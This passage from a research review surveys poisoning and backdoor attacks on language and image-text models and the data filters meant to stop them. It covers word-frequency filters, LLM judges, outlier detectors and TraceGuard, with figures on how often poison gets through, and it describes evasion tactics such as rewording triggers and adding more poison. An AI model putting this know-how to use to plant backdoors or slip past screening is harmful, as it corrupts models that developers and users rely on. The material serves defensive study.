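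Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a simpler score based on single words. They compare the suspect data with a reference collection that the defender trusts. If f(w) is the share of all words in the suspect data that are the word w, and f₀(w) is its share in a reference collection of N words, the score is

f(w) / (f₀(w) + 1/N).

The second term in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose both collections contain 5 million words, and a trigger occurs 250 times in the suspect data and never in the reference. Its score is 250, while a word that is equally common in both collections scores about 1. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a score above the threshold.

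This score depends heavily on the reference collection. With ordinary Alpaca answers as the reference, the filter flagged Python functions, a database query and a short summary of Mark Twain's life. None of these contained a word that would ordinarily seem suspicious. The filter flagged them because the suspect data used some words and formatting marks more often than the reference did.

### A few hundred documents among millions

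In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, those documents make up a smaller share of the data as training sets grow.

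In a collection of 10 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.0025%. A rule that removes the most unusual 5% discards 500,000 documents. Even if these include all the poisoned ones, the defender loses 499,750 clean documents, or 1,999 for every poisoned one. The table also gives the loss at looser thresholds.

| Share removed | Documents removed | Clean documents lost per poisoned one, if the filter catches all 250 |
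|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 399 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 39 |
| 0.0025% | 250 | 0 |

If the score had no connection with the poison, the 5% rule would catch about 12 of the 250 documents and leave 238.

Developers of large models may be willing to lose 5% of their web text because they have so much of it. As with images, however, the filter removes mainly unusual material, such as rare languages and dialects. An attacker can also compensate for a fairly good filter by adding more poison. If the filter catches 90% of it, the attacker needs 2,500 documents to get 250 through, which is still only 0.025% of the collection.

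The main experiments by Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The poisoned documents contain gibberish themselves, so a filter that flags improbable text might find them. But web text also contains plenty of harmless gibberish, such as broken tables and badly scanned pages. An attacker who wanted a different behaviour could also use readable text.

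### When the whole data set is poisoned

Draganov and colleagues studied an attack at the opposite extreme, which they first described in February 2026 in a paper they have since revised. The poisoned answers are short, plausible replies to everyday requests, yet a model trained on them comes to favour a chosen person, country or religion. The researchers trained four language models on such data, with four different targets, and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite president, country, religion or leader.

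They report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data. One is a control that removes a random 10% of the examples, and another rewrites every answer instead of removing examples. Four more are basic and "oracle" versions of the word-frequency filter and of a judge, which is a language model that reads the examples and selects which to remove. In the oracle versions, the defender knows exactly what the attack is. The judge receives a full description of it, and the word filter uses a clean version of the same data set as its reference.

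The table shows how often the models named the attacker's target, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and target.

| Defence | Answers that name the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 48% |
| Rewriting every answer | 36% |

Models trained on clean data named the target in about 0.25% of answers. Random removal appears to have strengthened the attack by 5 points. This is probably chance variation between training runs, so the small differences among the filters mean little. Only rewriting had a clearly larger effect, and even with rewriting the attack worked more than a third of the time.

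In the study's main tests, neither the word filters nor the judges caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The oracle judge had little evidence to work with. In the data meant to favour the United Kingdom, for example, it flagged "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, and a list of fruits that included blackcurrants.

Draganov and colleagues also tried four filters on embeddings: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. The first three come from the work on image backdoors described earlier. Isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the rest. The researchers embedded each request together with its answer and ran the filters on part of their attack data, but none stopped the attack.

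These four results are weaker evidence about the filters than they appear. All four filters are designed to find a minority that differs from a clean majority, but the data sets consisted entirely of poison except where otherwise stated in the paper. Any data a filter kept was therefore still poisoned. SPECTRE, for example, had no clean data from which to estimate the spread.

The features were also unfavourable because the embeddings came from a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the poison, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures need a network that has learned it. A fairer test would mix the poison into a larger clean collection and use features from a model trained on the mixture, although this would lose the advantage of filtering before an expensive training run.

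Another of the 11 defences gives stronger evidence that individual poisoned examples are hard to recognise. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and of the poison for each of the four targets. It assigned only 40% of new examples to the correct one of these five groups, compared with 20% for random guessing. The attack also survived filtering with this classifier. An outlier filter has no labels to learn from, so it would probably do worse on the same examples, at least when it judges them one at a time.

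A fine-tuning data set could plausibly be entirely poisoned, since a developer may download or buy the whole set from one supplier, and that supplier may be the attacker. In that case, comparing examples within the set cannot reveal the poisoning. The developer can detect it only with outside information, such as a trusted reference collection or knowledge of where the data came from.

The effect of this attack appears to depend on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues need only a fixed number of poisoned documents. In a smaller experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had as much effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, a share of 40% in both cases. A defender could therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data without finding any of the poison, but Draganov and colleagues point out that the defender would need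 enough trusted data. Adding clean data would do little against such backdoors.

### A small share of poison from a crowd

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) examines a setting in which most of the training data is clean, as outlier filters require. A company fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users, and one malicious contributor submits examples that make the model more likely to repeat other people's questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of the other contributors' questions that he could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model.

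One study mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a collection of mathematics problems and tested three detectors of unusual text. CVDD learns a few reference vectors that describe normal text and scores each text by how poorly it matches them, much like a centroid filter with several centres. DATE trains a network on tasks such as spotting replaced words and treats a text as unusual if the network does badly on it, which is close to an improbability score. SIK transforms embeddings so that texts in sparse regions stand out. A fourth method used a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example.

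The researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% each time. In the table, the first number is the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, and the second is the share of the poisoned texts that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 36.9% / 38.8% | 13.6% / 14.3% |
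| DATE | 2.0% / 40.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 1.7% / 4.1% |

Five of the nine detector settings found no poison. Flagging texts at random would give about 2% for both numbers, so SIK's best result and the judge's precision were no better than guessing. CVDD did far better on the responses but still missed about 60 poisoned examples. For some models, 50 were enough to raise the leakage, so the attack might well have survived the best filter, although the study did not retrain a model on the filtered data.

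The zeros for instructions are weaker evidence than the others. The researchers removed repeated texts before running each detector, and DATE's two figures for instructions are consistent only if it found about two of five poisoned instructions. This suggests that the 100 poisoned examples shared only about five different instructions, so few that a detector could easily miss them all by chance.

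If this reading is right, removing the duplicates also removed the clearest sign of the attack. Five instructions that each occur about 20 times might have stood out in a collection of mostly different mathematics problems. Counting repeated instructions would then have been a useful filter, but an attacker who expected it could reword the instructions. In a general chat service, where many honest users send the same request, it would also flag honest requests.

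The detectors also had an advantage that real defenders lack, because the share of examples they flagged matched the true share of poison. All the benign examples came from one fairly uniform subject. Poison that resembles ordinary mathematics problems would probably stand out even less in a collection as varied as Alpaca.

### Triggers and odd words that filters catch

Simple filters stop some published attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on data from BackdoorLLM, a set of standard tests, where a made-up word accompanies every malicious answer. The word-frequency filter and the basic judge both found these examples. The made-up word gets a very high frequency score because it hardly occurs in normal text, and the judge can detect an openly harmful answer without being told which attack to look for.

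Information about the attack helped filters catch subtler poison. Both oracle filters worked against a data set that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler through facts about him. Another data set uses Israeli dishes to plant a hidden behaviour. The oracle word filter caught none of this poison, while the oracle judge caught all of it without removing any clean examples. The names of dishes are ordinary words, so their frequency was not enough to identify them as poison, but a judge told what they were for could recognise them.

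In another test, Draganov and colleagues used two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers, based on a 2025 paper by Davies and colleagues. Given a full description of each attack, GPT-5 removed all 1,035 poisoned examples of each kind and kept all 1,035 clean ones. However, the clean examples were plain multiple-choice questions that looked quite different from the poisoned ones. GPT-5 might also have removed innocent requests of the same form as the poisoned examples, but the test did not include any.

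Most defenders will not have such descriptions. They can write one after an attack becomes public, and a judge can then search old and new data for the attack. Against an unknown attack, defenders have to rely on something the attack cannot easily do without.

### TraceGuard: looking for what the attack needs

Li and colleagues based TraceGuard, their filter for image-text data, on what poisoned examples have in common. They reason that an attacker can often hide an anomaly without weakening the attack. But a small amount of poison has to change what the model learns from a much larger clean collection, so the poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction. The researchers expect this shared effect to leave traces, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures.

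Image-text data make such traces easier to find than text alone, because every example has two parts that the defender can compare. TraceGuard uses CLIP, a public pair of networks that place pictures and texts in a common feature space. It takes the ten pictures most similar to a given picture and calculates how similar the given text is, on average, to the texts that accompany them:

support(i) = (1/k) × (sum of the similarity between text i and text j, over the k nearest pictures j).

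Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the ten nearest pictures show dogs with captions about dogs. A genuine caption might have an average similarity of 0.8 to those captions, and a caption about a bowl of fruit only 0.2. A low average makes a caption suspicious. The calculation resembles the neighbour vote for labels, but it measures the degree of similarity between texts instead of counting exact matches.

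TraceGuard also makes this calculation in the other direction, from texts to pictures, and adds four related measures:

- how far the result changes when one follows picture neighbours first and text neighbours second, or the reverse
- how much less similar the neighbours are in one form than in the other
- how common the example's most frequent phrase is in the whole collection
- how much the support rises when one phrase is deleted from the text

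The last measure can expose a trigger phrase, because the rest of the caption may fit the picture well once the phrase is gone.

No single measure worked well against every attack. When Li and colleagues set the threshold to remove 5% of the clean data, phrase frequency caught all the poison from one attack, and the first of the four measures above caught 90% of the poison from another. Against BadCLIP, the best measure caught only 28%. TraceGuard therefore looks for examples that rank high in several combinations of the measures, and chooses the share to remove as described earlier.

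The researchers tested TraceGuard against 19 attack configurations, covering models that match images with text, models that answer questions about images, and image encoders reused for other tasks. It removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The table compares it with three other filters on seven of the attacks. CLIPScore removes pairs whose image and text match poorly. VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether the two are consistent. Detect-CLIP measures the density of the data around each example in feature space, so it is the closest of the three to the outlier filters in earlier sections.

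| Poison removed | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
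| Clean data removed, average | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

CLIPScore works well when the attacker pairs a picture with the wrong text, as in the targeted attack, but detects nothing when the text in the poisoned pairs matches the picture. Detect-CLIP removed only a slightly larger share of the poison than of the clean data. Poisoned examples that have many similar copies can lie in a region as dense as any other, as in the attacks on k-NN filters.

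After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. At least one of the 13 is not evidence that the filter works, because the CorruptEncoder attack had a success rate of only 0.02% before filtering. Against CBV, TraceGuard missed a tenth of the poisoned data, and the success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.8%. The share of clean data removed ranged from zero for three attacks to 16.2% for one.

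Tests with attackers who knew about TraceGuard gave mixed support to the idea that hiding the poison weakens the attack. When the attackers changed both the pictures and the wording in BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison in one version, but the changes also cut the attack's success without a filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. A second attack, which uses a text trigger, lost less of its effect. When the attackers used just two alternative phrasings, TraceGuard caught 12.7% of the poison, and the attack's success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

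Li and colleagues also note that the results depend on which network supplies the features, and that TraceGuard does not fully recover when several attacks affect the same collection. Its failure on BadCLIP++ at poison rates below 5% matters most for web-scale data, where 250 poisoned documents among 10 million would be a share 2,000 times smaller than 5%. In the researchers' tests on up to about 600,000 examples, the running time of the filter's early stages grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so computing time may be less of an obstacle than finding so little poison.

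### Guidance and current practice

The OWASP Foundation, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Draganov and colleagues cite this list when describing the impression that data defences could prevent such attacks. They also cite guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, US agencies and others issued in November 2023. The practical reason to screen data first is that it can catch an attack before the developer has paid for a training run.

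Much of the filtering of large datasets serves purposes other than removing poison. The curators of public image-text collections such as LAION and DataComp select pairs for quality, often by how well the picture and text match. Li and colleagues note that poor quality differs from malicious influence, and their results with CLIPScore show how much protection a match score alone can give against poison. Researchers have also filtered pre-training text to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A filter can recognise such text by its subject, but it can't recognise poison this way when the poison consists of ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

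Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data come from and testing the model after training, in addition to examining the data. In their own tests, they asked each trained model directly about its loyalties and favourite things. A judge found something wrong with all four poisoned models every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean one, but rarely worked out what the attacker wanted. When the attack showed only in the presence of a trigger, the same questions led the judge to suspect one poisoned model in 80% of trials and the other three in at most 20%, compared with 10% for the clean model.
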